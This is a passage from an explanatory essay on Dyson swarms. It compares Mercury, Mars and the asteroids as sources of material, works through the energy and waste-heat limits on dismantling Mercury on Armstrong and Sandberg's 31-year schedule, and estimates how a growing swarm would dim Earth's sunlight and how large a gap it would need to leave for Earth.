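A swarm would need more matter over time to replace damaged collectors, but not much if the film is thin. If the 0.001-millimetre iron film lasted a century and builders recycled none of it, half of Mercury would keep a complete swarm supplied for about 50,000 years, and the asteroid belt would do so for about 700.

### Mercury, Mars or the asteroids

Armstrong and Sandberg choose Mercury, while Smith chooses Mars, mainly because their goals differ. Smith wants to match humanity's energy use in 2019, about 18.5 trillion watts, using people and machines sent from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg want most of the Sun's output and assume that machines can do all the work.

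| | Mercury | Mars | Asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (kg) | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| Sunlight (watts per square metre) | 9,100 | 590 | 190 at 2.7 AU |
| Energy to escape the body's gravity (megajoules per kilogram) | 9 | 13 | 0.13 from Ceres, less from the others |
| Mass per area if all of it surrounded the Sun at Mercury's distance | 7.8 kg/m² | 15 kg/m² | 57 g/m² |

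Smith prefers Mars because it is easier to reach and to work on. By his figures, a spacecraft from Earth must change its speed by 12.58 kilometres per second to enter orbit around Mercury, but by only 2.83 kilometres per second for Mars. Temperatures on Mercury's surface range from −170 to 449 degrees Celsius, which limits the choice of materials. These are good reasons to choose Mars if the project keeps sending cargo from Earth, but they matter less if one shipment of machines can build all the later machines.

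Mercury has the advantage of stronger sunlight. A collector at Mars needs about 15.5 times the area of one at Mercury to gather the same power. Smith calculates 23 times because his table gives the radius of Mars's orbit as 1.88 AU, which is actually the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The radius is 1.52 AU.

His satellites would also orbit Mars, at an altitude of 55 kilometres, so the design could never grow into a Dyson swarm. Even a complete shell around Mars at that height would catch about 2 × 10^16 watts, less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output.

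Mercury and Mars differ less in composition than their reputations suggest. Armstrong and Sandberg describe Mercury as 70 percent metal and 30 percent silicate rock, but nearly all of the iron is in the core. Smith gives the iron content of Mercury's crust as only 1 percent by weight, compared with 14 percent on Mars. Mercury's crust has more silicon, at 29 percent against 23, and more magnesium and aluminium, which also make good mirrors. Builders on Mercury could therefore start with silicon and light metals and use iron as they dug deeper. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise suggest that the first collectors might have to contain less iron.

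Mars is especially short of carbon outside its thin atmosphere, and Smith notes that carbon is needed to refine silicon. Asteroids could help, since most of those in the belt are rich in carbon. Some are largely iron and nickel.

Launching matter off an asteroid takes almost no energy, but moving it to Mercury's distance from the Sun takes a lot, because the asteroid's orbit is slower and much wider than Mercury's. A launcher would have to slow the matter by about 9 kilometres per second to drop it that far towards the Sun, which takes 41 megajoules per kilogram, over four times the energy needed to escape Mercury's gravity. The matter would then arrive about 15 kilometres per second too fast for a circular orbit at that distance.

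Thin collectors could avoid both problems by sailing on sunlight. A reflecting foil of 57 grams per square metre, tilted so that sunlight slowed it down, would spiral from the middle of the belt to Mercury's distance in roughly 20 years. Builders would have to make it in the belt, where sunlight is nearly 50 times weaker than at Mercury. If they left the collectors there, the belt's whole mass would provide only 1.2 grams per square metre, less than a reflecting statite weighs.

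Mercury is the best single source for a complete swarm. It has over a hundred times the mass of the asteroid belt, and its matter is already where the collectors would go. The time needed to dismantle it depends on power and heat. The asteroids suit a small swarm, or builders who can make extremely light equipment.

### A silicon sphere beyond Earth's orbit

A recently proposed partial sphere of solar panels would need far more matter than any foil and collect far less power. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that the panels, placed at 2.13 AU, would take 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon and generate 1.56 × 10^25 watts, about 4 percent of the Sun's output. The silicon alone would equal 39 percent of Mercury's mass, or 54 asteroid belts. The foil of 50 grams per square metre around the whole Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about one-sixtieth as much.

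The figures differ partly because Peters places the panels outside Earth's orbit, to keep them cool and to let life on Earth continue. They would cover 22 percent of a sphere around the Sun with a radius of 2.13 AU, according to the solar industry publication pv magazine. That is 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, nearly seven times the area of a full sphere at Mercury's distance. Each square metre would receive a thirtieth of the sunlight it would at Mercury's distance.

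Thickness accounts for most of the rest. The silicon averages 0.46 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer 0.2 millimetres thick. That is close to the wafers in ordinary solar panels and about nine times the mass per area of the foil. The panels would also convert about 18 percent of the light they intercept, compared with the third that Armstrong and Sandberg assume. Together, the weaker sunlight, thicker material and lower efficiency mean that Peters's design uses about 500 times as much matter per watt as the foil. The gap between two complete designs would be smaller, because the foil figure leaves out conversion equipment.

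Finding so much of one element is harder than finding the same mass of mixed rock. If Mercury is 30 percent rock and all of that rock is as rich in silicon as the crust, it contains about 3 × 10^22 kilograms of silicon. That is less than a quarter of what Peters's swarm requires, though the core may hold some more. A similar estimate for Mars gives about 1.1 × 10^23 kilograms, so the two planets together would have roughly enough. Venus, if its rock resembles Earth's, has about five times the required amount.

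Peters told pv magazine that builders could gather enough material in several ways. Thinner cells would make all of them easier. Covering the same area with the lunar design's 50-micron cells would take about 3.3 × 10^22 kilograms of silicon.

### When a swarm would need Earth's matter

Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon have a combined mass of about 5.9 × 10^24 kilograms, slightly less than Earth's. Spread over a complete sphere around the Sun, they would provide 140 kilograms per square metre at Mercury's distance, 21 at Earth's distance and 4.6 at 2.13 AU. Even if only half of this matter were usable, it would provide several times the mass per square metre that any of the collectors described above needs at each distance.

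Collecting the Sun's energy does not by itself require Earth's matter, even if collectors never get much lighter than today's satellites. The first satellites in SpaceX's orbital data-centre plan would provide about 70 watts of computing per kilogram. At that ratio, turning a third of the Sun's output into useful power would take 1.8 × 10^24 kilograms of equipment, less than 40 percent of the mass of Venus.

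Earth could supply little of the matter for a swarm meant for living in. Lacki assumes that habitats would weigh about a tonne per square metre, like the wall of a building, and calculates that a habitable sphere around the Sun would take 60 times the mass of Earth. At Mercury's distance, the other rocky bodies could supply a complete swarm weighing up to about 140 kilograms per square metre, and adding Earth would raise that limit to about 280. Both limits would halve if only half the matter was usable.

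This conclusion assumes that the builder can mine and manufacture on other planets. A builder that could work only on Earth would have to use Earth's matter, although a small swarm would need very little of it. Smith's figures imply that collectors one centimetre thick, with enough area at Earth's distance from the Sun to match humanity's energy use in 2019, would lower all of Earth's land by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, though he claims 2.9 metres.

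It also assumes that the builder wants power from the Sun and will dismantle other planets before Earth, and either assumption could be wrong. The first mines and factories would be on Earth, and a builder in a hurry might keep using them. An optimizer that needed matter for something other than collectors could have a use for Earth's even after building a complete swarm from Mercury.

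## Taking Mercury apart: energy, growth and heat

How long a swarm takes to build depends mostly on how fast its builders can lift matter off a planet. Mercury's gravity sets the minimum energy needed to take the whole planet apart. Its small surface limits how quickly builders could use that energy there without melting their machines.

### Mercury's binding energy

Lifting a kilogram from Mercury's surface and out of its gravity takes GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. That comes to 9.0 megajoules. As builders remove matter, the planet shrinks and its pull weakens, so later kilograms cost less. For a sphere of uniform density, adding up the cost layer by layer gives the binding energy U:

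U = ∫ (Gm/r) dm = (3/5) GM²/R

Here m and r are the mass and radius of what remains at each stage. With M = 3.30 × 10^23 kilograms and R = 2.44 × 10^6 metres, U is about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, the figure that Armstrong and Sandberg use. That averages 5.4 megajoules per kilogram, a little more than TNT releases. Mercury's dense iron core makes the true figure somewhat higher.

In about 1.3 hours, the Sun emits as much energy as it would take to dismantle Mercury. Humanity would need nearly three billion years to supply that energy at its present rate of use. Any plan to dismantle Mercury within a human lifetime therefore has to increase its own power supply enormously along the way.

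### Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule

Armstrong and Sandberg propose to do this by turning the first matter removed into collectors, which then power the removal of more. Their plan draws on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury and makes five assumptions:

1. The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury itself.
2. A third of the sunlight that collectors intercept reaches Mercury as usable power, after concentration, conversion and beaming.
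3. A tenth of that power launches material, for example with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing, or is lost.
4. Turning launched material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

At Mercury's distance, one square kilometre receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight, so the first array supplies 3 billion watts. A tenth of that lifts 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of this material becomes collectors. At Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 3.92 kilograms per square metre, five years of launches provide enough for about 670 square kilometres of collectors.

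Nothing launched comes into use for the first five years. Finished collectors then start to arrive, and each takes less than three days to produce the energy used to launch and process its material. By the end of year ten, the builders have about 670 times their original power, and they have already used the early part of that growth to launch more material.

If P(t) is the power available at time t, the process follows a simple equation with a delay:

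dP/dt = k × P(t − D)

D is the five-year wait, and k is the power that a year of launches eventually adds for each watt available, about 134 watts under these assumptions. Growth comes in five-year steps at first, then smooths into an exponential with rate λ, where λ = k × e^(−λD). This gives λ ≈ 0.98 per year, so power doubles every eight and a half months. The doubling time is much shorter than the five-year wait because each collector powers hundreds of replacements before the first of them delivers any power.

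Armstrong and Sandberg find that the builders would finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Solving the equation above gives about 35 years instead. Their list of assumptions does not fix the mass per area, and halving it brings the answer down to about 32 years. The 35-year version runs as follows:

| Year | Power available (watts) | Share of Mercury removed |
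|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^9 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^12 | under a billionth |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 0.00002% |
| 25 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 0.003% |
| 30 | 3.8 × 10^21 | 0.4% |
| 35 | 5 × 10^23 | 63% |
| 35.2 | 6 × 10^23 | 100% |

After three decades, Mercury would still look almost intact. Removing the last third of the planet would take about ten weeks, because power would be at its highest and what remained would have little gravity.

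Even then the swarm would not be complete. Everything launched in the previous five years would still be unprocessed, and the working collectors would supply only about half a percent of the finished swarm's power. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the full swarm would start working about 36 years after work began.

The plan also leaves out the large amount of energy needed to tilt the collectors' orbits. To surround the Sun, collectors have to follow orbits tilted at all angles, but everything launched from Mercury starts in nearly the same plane. Tilting the orbits takes an average of about 1.1 billion joules per kilogram, more than a hundred times the energy needed to leave Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg say only that placing collectors would be trivial at first and more complicated later. A collector produces that much energy in about two and a half weeks. Heavy collectors would also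 need propellant, but thin ones could use the pressure of sunlight to tilt their orbits gradually.

### Which assumptions matter

Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details "turn out to be not all that important" as long as the feedback works. That is true of some details but not of the five-year wait. Changing one assumption at a time in the same equation, and ignoring heat, gives these times:

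| Change | Years to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Start with 100 square kilometres of panels | 30 |
| Start with 0.01 square kilometres | 40 |
| Halve the conversion efficiency | 40 |
| Halve the share of power used for launching | 40 |
| Cut the launching share to a tenth of its value | 59 |
| Halve the mass per area of collectors | 32 |
| Cut the wait from five years to one | 10 |
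| Cut the wait to one month | 1.7 |

Starting with a hundred times as many panels saves only five years. A poor location also has little effect on the schedule. Mercury's day lasts 176 Earth days, as *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* notes, so a fixed array on the equator would spend months in darkness. It would average about a third of its noon power, delaying the whole schedule by a little over a year.

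Shortening the wait makes far more difference because it speeds up every round of growth. However, its length is the assumption with the least evidence. Engineers can calculate the efficiency of a solar cell or a launcher, but they have no working self-copying factory to time. Such a factory would have to make its own electronics and obtain every element it needed, including scarce ones.

Some people who discuss the plan think five years is much too slow for an industry run by advanced AI. One estimate starts with a million tonnes of equipment that doubles every month and reaches Mercury's mass after 48 doublings, or four years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a one-month doubling time would require cutting the wait to about four months. The monthly-doubling estimate leaves out heat, although the person who made it suggested that an industry spread over many cold asteroids might avoid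 this problem.

Another researcher rebuilt the model to account for refining and tested versions that used asteroids or placed collectors closer to the Sun. The results suggested that a complete swarm would take 20 to 60 years. The researcher has not published the model and calls this range a subjective opinion, so it adds little support to the 31-year figure. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the power used on Mercury can keep growing until the planet is gone.

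### How heat limits the work

Energy delivered to Mercury either leaves with the launched material or turns into heat that the planet, like Earth, must radiate away. *Eternity in six hours* raises the problem of cooling Mercury's core as the builders dig down to it and suggests they might use the core's heat to power the project. It does not calculate how hot the working surface would become.

The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers how hot the plan would make the planet. If Mercury absorbed the Sun's whole output, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate the energy away, about 17 times the temperature of the Sun's surface. The schedule never delivers that much power. In the 35-year version, power peaks at about 6 × 10^23 watts, and if nine-tenths of it became heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 19,000 kelvin. That is still far too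 hot for any known material to stay solid. Most of Mercury's material melts at around 2,000 kelvin and boils at 3,000 or below, and the essay puts the highest known melting point, that of a compound of tantalum, hafnium and carbon, at about 4,000.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law limits the power. The essay assumes that half the energy lifts material and half becomes heat, which is more generous than Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that only one-tenth lifts material. With an even split, the lifting power can't exceed the power that the surface radiates. Dividing Mercury's binding energy by that power gives about 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin and about 50 years at 4,000.

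These times are too short, because the planet loses radiating surface as it shrinks. Its gravity weakens too, and the two effects combine in a simple way. If ρ is the planet's density, the rate at which builders can remove mass is:

dm/dt = 4πr²σT⁴ / (Gm/r) = 3σT⁴ / Gρ

The radius drops out, so the builders remove the same number of kilograms per second from start to finish. Taking the whole planet apart then takes five-thirds as long as the simple calculation suggests:

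| Surface temperature | Heat radiated at full size (watts) | Years, half becomes heat, fixed size | Years, half becomes heat, shrinking planet | Years, nine-tenths becomes heat, shrinking planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 | 13,000 | 22,000 | 200,000 |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 | 840 | 1,400 | 13,000 |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 | 280 | 2,500 |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 | 50 | 90 | 790 |

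Ordinary machinery might work only under the conditions in the first row, and even 1,000 kelvin is too hot for any electronics in use today. At 2,000 kelvin, the launchers would stand on molten rock and metal.

The schedule would hit this limit early. With nine-tenths of the power becoming heat, the surface would reach 1,000 kelvin in about year 23, when the builders had removed about five millionths of the planet. Accepting 4,000 kelvin would postpone the limit only to about year 29, with 99.9 percent of Mercury still in place. The 31-year figure depends on the last few years of growth, which the heat limit rules out.

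### Focused sunlight and beamed power

A separate objection is that mirrors could not deliver enough sunlight to Mercury. No arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. If one could, it would heat an object above the temperature of the Sun's surface, and an engine running between that object and the Sun could produce work from the Sun's heat alone, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

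At best, mirrors could make the Sun appear to fill Mercury's sky. Each square metre of Mercury would then receive as much power as a square metre of the Sun emits. The Sun is 285 times as wide as Mercury, so the total would be the Sun's output divided by 285 squared, or about 4.7 × 10^21 watts. Some critics have put the limit near 10^15 watts because they mistakenly took the Sun to be half a million times as wide as Mercury.

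Even the correct ceiling is less than a hundredth of the power used at the end of the schedule. Sandberg replies that the plan does not rely on mirrors to deliver the energy. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the collectors convert the light, then beam the power to Mercury, for example as microwaves that antennas turn back into electricity.

The reply is right about the physics. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder cannot disappear, but each collector's waste heat carries it away. The electricity can be concentrated without limit. Fusion experiments already use electricity to heat gas to over 100 million degrees, and solar panels could supply that electricity.

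But conversion only gets the power to Mercury, and any that becomes heat there must still leave through the surface. With solid machinery at its limit of about 4,000 kelvin, the surface could shed 1.1 × 10^21 watts of heat. Mirrors alone could supply more than that, so the machinery would melt before the builders reached the focusing limit.

### Ways to lose less heat on Mercury

One way to dismantle Mercury faster is to waste less energy. With a surface at 1,000 kelvin, losing 1 percent of the power instead of half would cut the time from 22,000 years to about 230, and losing 0.1 percent would cut it to 22. Armstrong and Sandberg say that superconducting electromagnetic launchers could in theory approach perfect efficiency, though for launches to other galaxies they assume an efficiency of at least 50 percent. Known superconductors also have to stay far colder than 1,000 kelvin, and cooling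 them would release more heat.

The launcher, the equipment that receives the power beams and the digging would all produce waste heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* predicts that the receiving equipment would get hottest. Mills on Earth use roughly 10 kilowatt-hours to grind a tonne of ore, which is nearly 1 percent of the average energy needed to lift that tonne off Mercury. Builders aiming for 0.1 percent losses would therefore have to launch rock in large pieces and do nearly all the processing in space.

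The launched material could also carry some heat away. At the essay's heat capacity for Mercury's minerals, a kilogram launched 1,000 kelvin hotter than it started would carry away half a megajoule, about a tenth of the average launch energy. If the whole operation were more than about 90 percent efficient, the cargo could in principle remove all the waste heat. This works best for cool surface rock. Most of the interior is already hot, and part of the core is molten, so this material could absorb much less heat before becoming impossible to handle.

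Storing the heat inside the planet would delay overheating only briefly. Rock conducts so slowly that the heat would spread only about 25 metres down in ten years. Even if builders could spread it evenly through all of Mercury, the Sun's full output would warm the planet by more than 2 kelvin every second.

The essay also considers larger radiators, held above the surface on orbital rings, which are hypothetical bands of fast-moving material around a planet that support platforms. Removing Mercury at a steady pace over 31 years, with half the energy becoming heat at 1,000 kelvin, would require radiators with about 720 times the planet's surface area.

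A more promising idea in the essay is to release most of the heat away from the planet's surface. Machines would throw rock only a few hundred metres up, and heavy cup-shaped satellites would sweep past and catch it at high speed. Each satellite would lose some momentum carrying the rock away, and would absorb the heat of the impact, which it could radiate into space. But each kilogram caught would release about 9 megajoules, more than enough to vaporise a kilogram of iron, so the satellites would have to be much heavier than their catch and survive repeated impacts. Nobody has worked out how large they would need to be or how soon they could be used again.

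### Lighter collectors and smaller bodies

Builders who need only a little of Mercury can avoid most of the heat problem. At 1,000 kelvin, with half the energy becoming heat, they could launch about 1.5 × 10^19 kilograms a year. If half of that mass is usable, launching enough for a complete swarm would take about 280 years with foil of 50 grams per square metre, 45 years with the thin iron film and 9 years with reflecting statites. Growing to that launch rate would take perhaps another 10 to 15 years.

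The foil swarm would remove only about 1.3 percent of the planet, roughly the top 19 kilometres of a crust that averages about 35 kilometres thick. Sandberg has said he now prefers very light foil to the heavier collectors in the plan, and that such a swarm would need only the largest asteroids and no material from Mercury. The times above leave out engines, radiators and solar cells.

Heat from launching is a minor problem on asteroids. A body's binding energy grows with the fifth power of its radius but its surface only with the square, so small bodies can shed the heat easily. The formula above gives about the same removal rate, in kilograms per second, for any single body of a given density, so builders working on a thousand asteroids could remove material roughly a thousand times as fast as from one. At 1,000 kelvin, with half the energy becoming heat, dismantling Ceres, the largest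 asteroid, would take 25 years, compared with 22,000 for Mercury. On such small bodies, refining would produce much more heat than launching, but factories could refine the material in space, using their own radiators.

Running an industry on asteroids would be difficult. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that they are a poor base for self-copying machines because the materials needed lie on different bodies in different orbits, and extremely weak gravity makes material hard to handle. He prefers a large moon, where gravity helps keep material under control. Builders could ease this problem by setting up factories on the Moon or Mercury and sending mining equipment to the asteroids, but travel would add years to each early round of growth.

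*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also considers crashing Ceres into Mercury to knock matter loose. At the speed of an object falling in from the middle of the asteroid belt, Ceres would deliver energy equal to about 7 percent of Mercury's binding energy, and the whole belt would deliver about 17 percent. Much of that energy would become heat, and most of the debris would fall back to Mercury.

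Boiling the planet away would take far more power. At 97,000 kelvin, iron atoms would move at an average of 6,000 metres a second, faster than Mercury's escape velocity of about 4,300. Heating the planet until the average iron atom reached escape velocity would take about 6 percent of the Sun's output, though some atoms would escape at lower power. Builders would already need a large swarm to supply that power, and they would have to collect the hot vapour as it spread around the Sun.

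### Spinning a planet apart

In a 1966 paper on how to look for alien technology, Dyson proposed his own method, which was to spin a planet until matter flies off its equator. This avoids launching material piece by piece. Wright describes the paper as showing that dismantled planets could in principle supply enough matter for a sphere metres thick. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Dyson called his methods "crude and clumsy" because he wanted to show only that physics allows such projects.

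The method turns the planet into the rotor of an electric motor. Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever happened to Dyson spheres* describes metal grids laid over a planet like Jupiter and huge solar-powered satellites that apply strong magnetic fields to them. The magnetic forces would take tens of thousands of years to spin the planet apart. In his Web of Stories interview, Dyson compared the device to a homopolar generator, a machine in which a conductor turns in a steady magnetic field, and credited the idea to the novelist Olaf Stapledon.

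Mercury now turns once every 59 days. If builders spun it faster, it would start to break up when its day was about 85 minutes long, the time a satellite would take to orbit just above its surface. If it kept its shape until then, its rotational energy would be GM²/5R, exactly a third of its binding energy. A real planet would bulge and start losing matter sooner. The first matter to leave would orbit Mercury instead of escaping, so the builders would have to keep adding energy.

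The heat limit also applies here, though less severely. Most of the energy goes into motion, but electrical resistance warms the grids and bending the planet warms its interior. Large generators on Earth lose only about 1 percent of their power. At that rate of loss, a surface at 1,000 kelvin would again allow Mercury to be taken apart in a few centuries. Dyson's much longer time would suit a far larger planet. Supplying Jupiter's binding energy over 30,000 years would take about half a percent of the Sun's output.

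*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests spinning Mercury apart with light instead of magnets. If the whole solar output struck one side of the planet, the pressure of the light would spin it up to escape velocity at the equator in 11 years by the essay's arithmetic, or about 14 by its formula for a uniform sphere. But light carries very little momentum for its energy. In 14 years, the beam would deliver about 90,000 times Mercury's binding energy, so the surface would have to absorb less than three millionths of the light to stay below 4,000 kelvin. The best laboratory mirrors can do that for a single colour, but these mirrors would have to cover half a planet, and the builders would already need a complete swarm to power the beam.

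### What survives of the 31-year figure

The first two decades of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule need no more power than Mercury could safely radiate as heat. If machines can build collectors from raw rock in five years, one square kilometre of panels could grow in about 20 years into a supply thousands of times larger than humanity's present energy use. Faster factories would shorten the growth time, and a tenfold or even hundredfold error in the starting size would change it by only a few years.

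Growth would continue at the heat limit, but it would no longer be exponential. With a surface at 1,000 kelvin and half the energy becoming heat, the builders could launch enough of the heavy collectors each year to add about 6 × 10^21 watts, nearly 300 million times what humanity uses today. At that rate, they would complete about half a percent of the swarm in a century.

Dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years would require wasting almost none of the energy as heat on the planet, or finding some way to send that heat elsewhere. The laws of physics allow this, but no design comes close to showing how to do it. Machines that worked on the surface and wasted as much energy as the plan assumes would take hundreds to hundreds of thousands of years, depending on how hot they could run. A complete swarm could still be finished within decades if its collectors and their equipment were light enough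 to need only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass.

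## When a swarm would block Earth's sunlight, and how it could avoid doing so

A collector can shade Earth only while it is between Earth and the Sun. The lines of sight from Earth to the Sun's disc pass through one part in 73,000 of a sphere at Mercury's distance. Collectors elsewhere on that sphere, or orbiting farther out than Earth, do not affect Earth's sunlight.

The collectors keep moving, though, so as some leave the line of sight, others enter it. In an evenly spread swarm, the part between Earth and the Sun is as dense as any other, so the share of sunlight Earth loses is about equal to the swarm's covering fraction. A swarm with a covering fraction of 10 percent blocks about 10 percent of Earth's sunlight.

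Collectors in random orbits overlap, so a large swarm blocks less sunlight than its total area would suggest. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* gives the share of light blocked as 1 − e^−τ, where τ is the collectors' total area divided by the area of a full sphere at their distance from the Sun. For a small swarm, this is almost equal to τ. To cut Earth's light to 1 percent, the collectors would need 4.6 times the sphere's area. Builders could avoid the overlap by steering the collectors, but according to the paper, the manoeuvres would become more elaborate as the number of collectors grows.

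### The timetable of dimming

If the covering fraction doubles at a steady rate until it reaches 1, then log₂(1/s) doublings remain when Earth has lost a share s of its light. That is about 6.6 doublings after a 1 percent loss and one after a 50 percent loss.

The table gives the time left before completion in three cases. Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply the 8.5-month doubling time. The last column is for a foil swarm made from Mercury over about 280 years, at the steady rate that waste heat allows.

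| Share of Earth's light lost | Doublings left | Doubling every year | Doubling every 8.5 months | Steady building over 280 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 years | 7 years | almost 280 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 4.7 years | 277 years |
| 6% | 4.1 | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 263 years |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 2.4 years | 252 years |
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 8.5 months | 140 years |

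Because the swarm would grow exponentially, people on Earth would have little warning. The Sun's brightness varies by about 0.1 percent over its 11-year cycle, so the dimming would stand out from natural changes only in the swarm's last ten doublings. On the 31-year schedule for dismantling Mercury, nearly all of the dimming would come after the planet was gone, because the plan allows five years to turn launched material into working collectors. Earth would lose the first 1 percent of its sunlight in about year 32 and nearly all the rest by year 36.

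If collectors were built at a steady rate, Earth would lose the first 1 percent of its sunlight within three years of the first ones entering service, but losing half would take more than a century.

### Effects on climate and plants

The cooling estimates here include only the loss of sunlight. Infrared from the warm collectors would replace some or even most of the lost heat, but plants can't use infrared for photosynthesis.

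A 1 percent loss of sunlight would reduce the amount Earth absorbs by 2.4 watts per square metre. That would nearly cancel the net effect of human activity on Earth's heat balance since 1750, which is about 2.7 watts per square metre, including the cooling effect of air pollution. If climate feedbacks had their usual strength, Earth would eventually cool by about 2 kelvin, roughly a third of the temperature difference between the recent climate and the coldest part of the last ice age. The direct effect on plants would be too small to notice among ordinary changes in the weather.

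A 10 percent loss of sunlight could freeze the whole planet. As ice spreads, it reflects more sunlight, which cools Earth further, and beyond some point the ice reaches the equator. In the climate model used by *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (2026), reducing sunlight to 94 percent of its present value was enough to cause this. In earlier models that the paper cites, sunlight had to fall further, to between 89.5 and 92 percent. The paper suggests that its model freezes more easily because its snow is very bright, reflecting up to 85 percent of the light in a cold climate. The threshold is uncertain, but a 10 percent loss exceeds it in most of these models.

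If plants died, less dimming could be enough to freeze Earth, because bare rock can reflect more light than vegetation. In the simpler model of *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026), a planet with continents of bare granite froze at 95 percent of today's sunlight when carbon dioxide was between 100 and 400 parts per million. In the same model, a planet that started out frozen stayed frozen even at full modern sunlight, so restoring the light might not thaw Earth.

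Earth would freeze slowly because the oceans hold so much heat. If Earth lost 10 percent of its sunlight, the oceans would at first cool by about one kelvin every 14 years. A swarm that doubled every year would be complete long before the ice reached the equator, so darkness would harm living things before a global freeze did. The freeze would matter more if the builders worked slowly or stopped at a partial swarm.

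Plant growth would decline more gradually than sunlight, because a single leaf in full sun often receives more light than it can use. A whole field of crops, with its shaded lower leaves, uses nearly all the light it receives, so a 10 percent loss of light would directly reduce growth by up to about 10 percent, and a 50 percent loss by up to half. Noon sunlight at half strength is still brighter than most overcast days, so plants would keep growing wherever it stayed warm enough. At about 1 percent of full sunlight, shade plants and plankton make only about as much sugar as they burn. A complete swarm with no gap for Earth would reduce sunlight below that level.

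### How large a gap Earth needs

Earth receives 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, but a swarm would have to leave a larger share of the sphere open to avoid blocking any of that light, because the Sun is not a point. If it were, a circular gap with a radius of about 2,500 kilometres would be enough at Mercury's distance, and some people who discuss the problem give that size.

But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and every part of its disc sends light to every part of Earth's day side. All of that light travels inside a cone that narrows from the Sun's width to Earth's. If a is the swarm's distance from the Sun, d is Earth's, R☉ is the Sun's radius and R is Earth's, the radius r of the cone where it passes through the swarm is:

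r = R☉(1 − a/d) + R(a/d)

For a swarm at Mercury's distance, a/d is 0.387, so:

r = 695,700 × 0.613 + 6,371 × 0.387 ≈ 429,000 kilometres

The gap's share of the sphere is r²/4a², or 1.4 × 10^-5, about 30,000 times the point-source estimate. If the builders left only the smaller hole given by that estimate, only a speck of the Sun's surface would be visible from any place on Earth. Each place would get one thirty-thousandth of its normal sunlight, and noon would be about 13 times as bright as a full moon.

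The gap also has to follow Earth around the Sun. Over a year it sweeps out a band along the plane of Earth's orbit, and the point-source estimate makes this band too narrow by a factor of about 170. Both the gap and the band shrink as the swarm moves outwards:

| Distance of swarm from the Sun | Radius of gap (km) | Gap's share of sphere | Share swept in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 AU | 650,000 | 9.6 × 10^-4 | 6.2% |
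| 0.39 AU (Mercury) | 430,000 | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 0.74% |
| 0.72 AU (Venus) | 200,000 | 8.3 × 10^-7 | 0.18% |
| 0.90 AU | 75,000 | 7.8 × 10^-8 | 0.06% |

A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need a gap about 580,000 kilometres in radius, or 0.0025% of the sphere's area, to keep both Earth and the Moon sunlit all month.

### Catching the light that misses Earth

About 5.2 × 10^21 watts of sunlight would pass through the gap at Mercury's distance, and only one part in 30,000 of it would hit Earth. At Earth's orbit, the light would cover a circle some 2.2 million kilometres in radius, centred on Earth. Collectors just beyond Earth could catch nearly all of it without shading the planet. The builders would then lose only the light that lands on Earth and the Moon. That loss is close to 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, although the gap has to let through a much larger fraction.

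The outer collectors could form a permanent belt just outside Earth's orbit. The belt would need about a tenth of the inner swarm's total area, and each collector would be in use only while Earth was passing, less than 1 percent of the time. A patch of collectors that kept pace with Earth would need less than 0.04 percent of the inner swarm's area, but the builders would have to hold it in position.

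### Why no band stays empty

Collectors on ordinary orbits can't leave a permanently empty band around the swarm in the plane of Earth's orbit, which would seem to be the simplest way to let sunlight reach Earth. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, so the plane of a tilted orbit always meets Earth's along a line through the Sun. A collector on a tilted orbit therefore crosses Earth's plane twice on every trip, and one whose orbit isn't tilted stays in that plane. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025), a study of how large swarms break down, uses the same geometry to count how often the belts of a swarm cut through one another.

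A swarm that covers only a small fraction of the sphere around the Sun can still severely dim Earth's sunlight at particular times of year. Mercury's orbit is tilted by 7 degrees to Earth's, and the planet passes in front of the Sun 13 or 14 times a century, always in May or November, when Earth is near the line where the two orbital planes meet. Collectors launched from Mercury would start out in Mercury's orbital plane. A continuous belt of them 860,000 kilometres tall would cover only 0.7 percent of the sphere at that distance, but twice a year it would briefly hide the whole Sun from Earth, and it would hide part of the Sun for about a week before and after.

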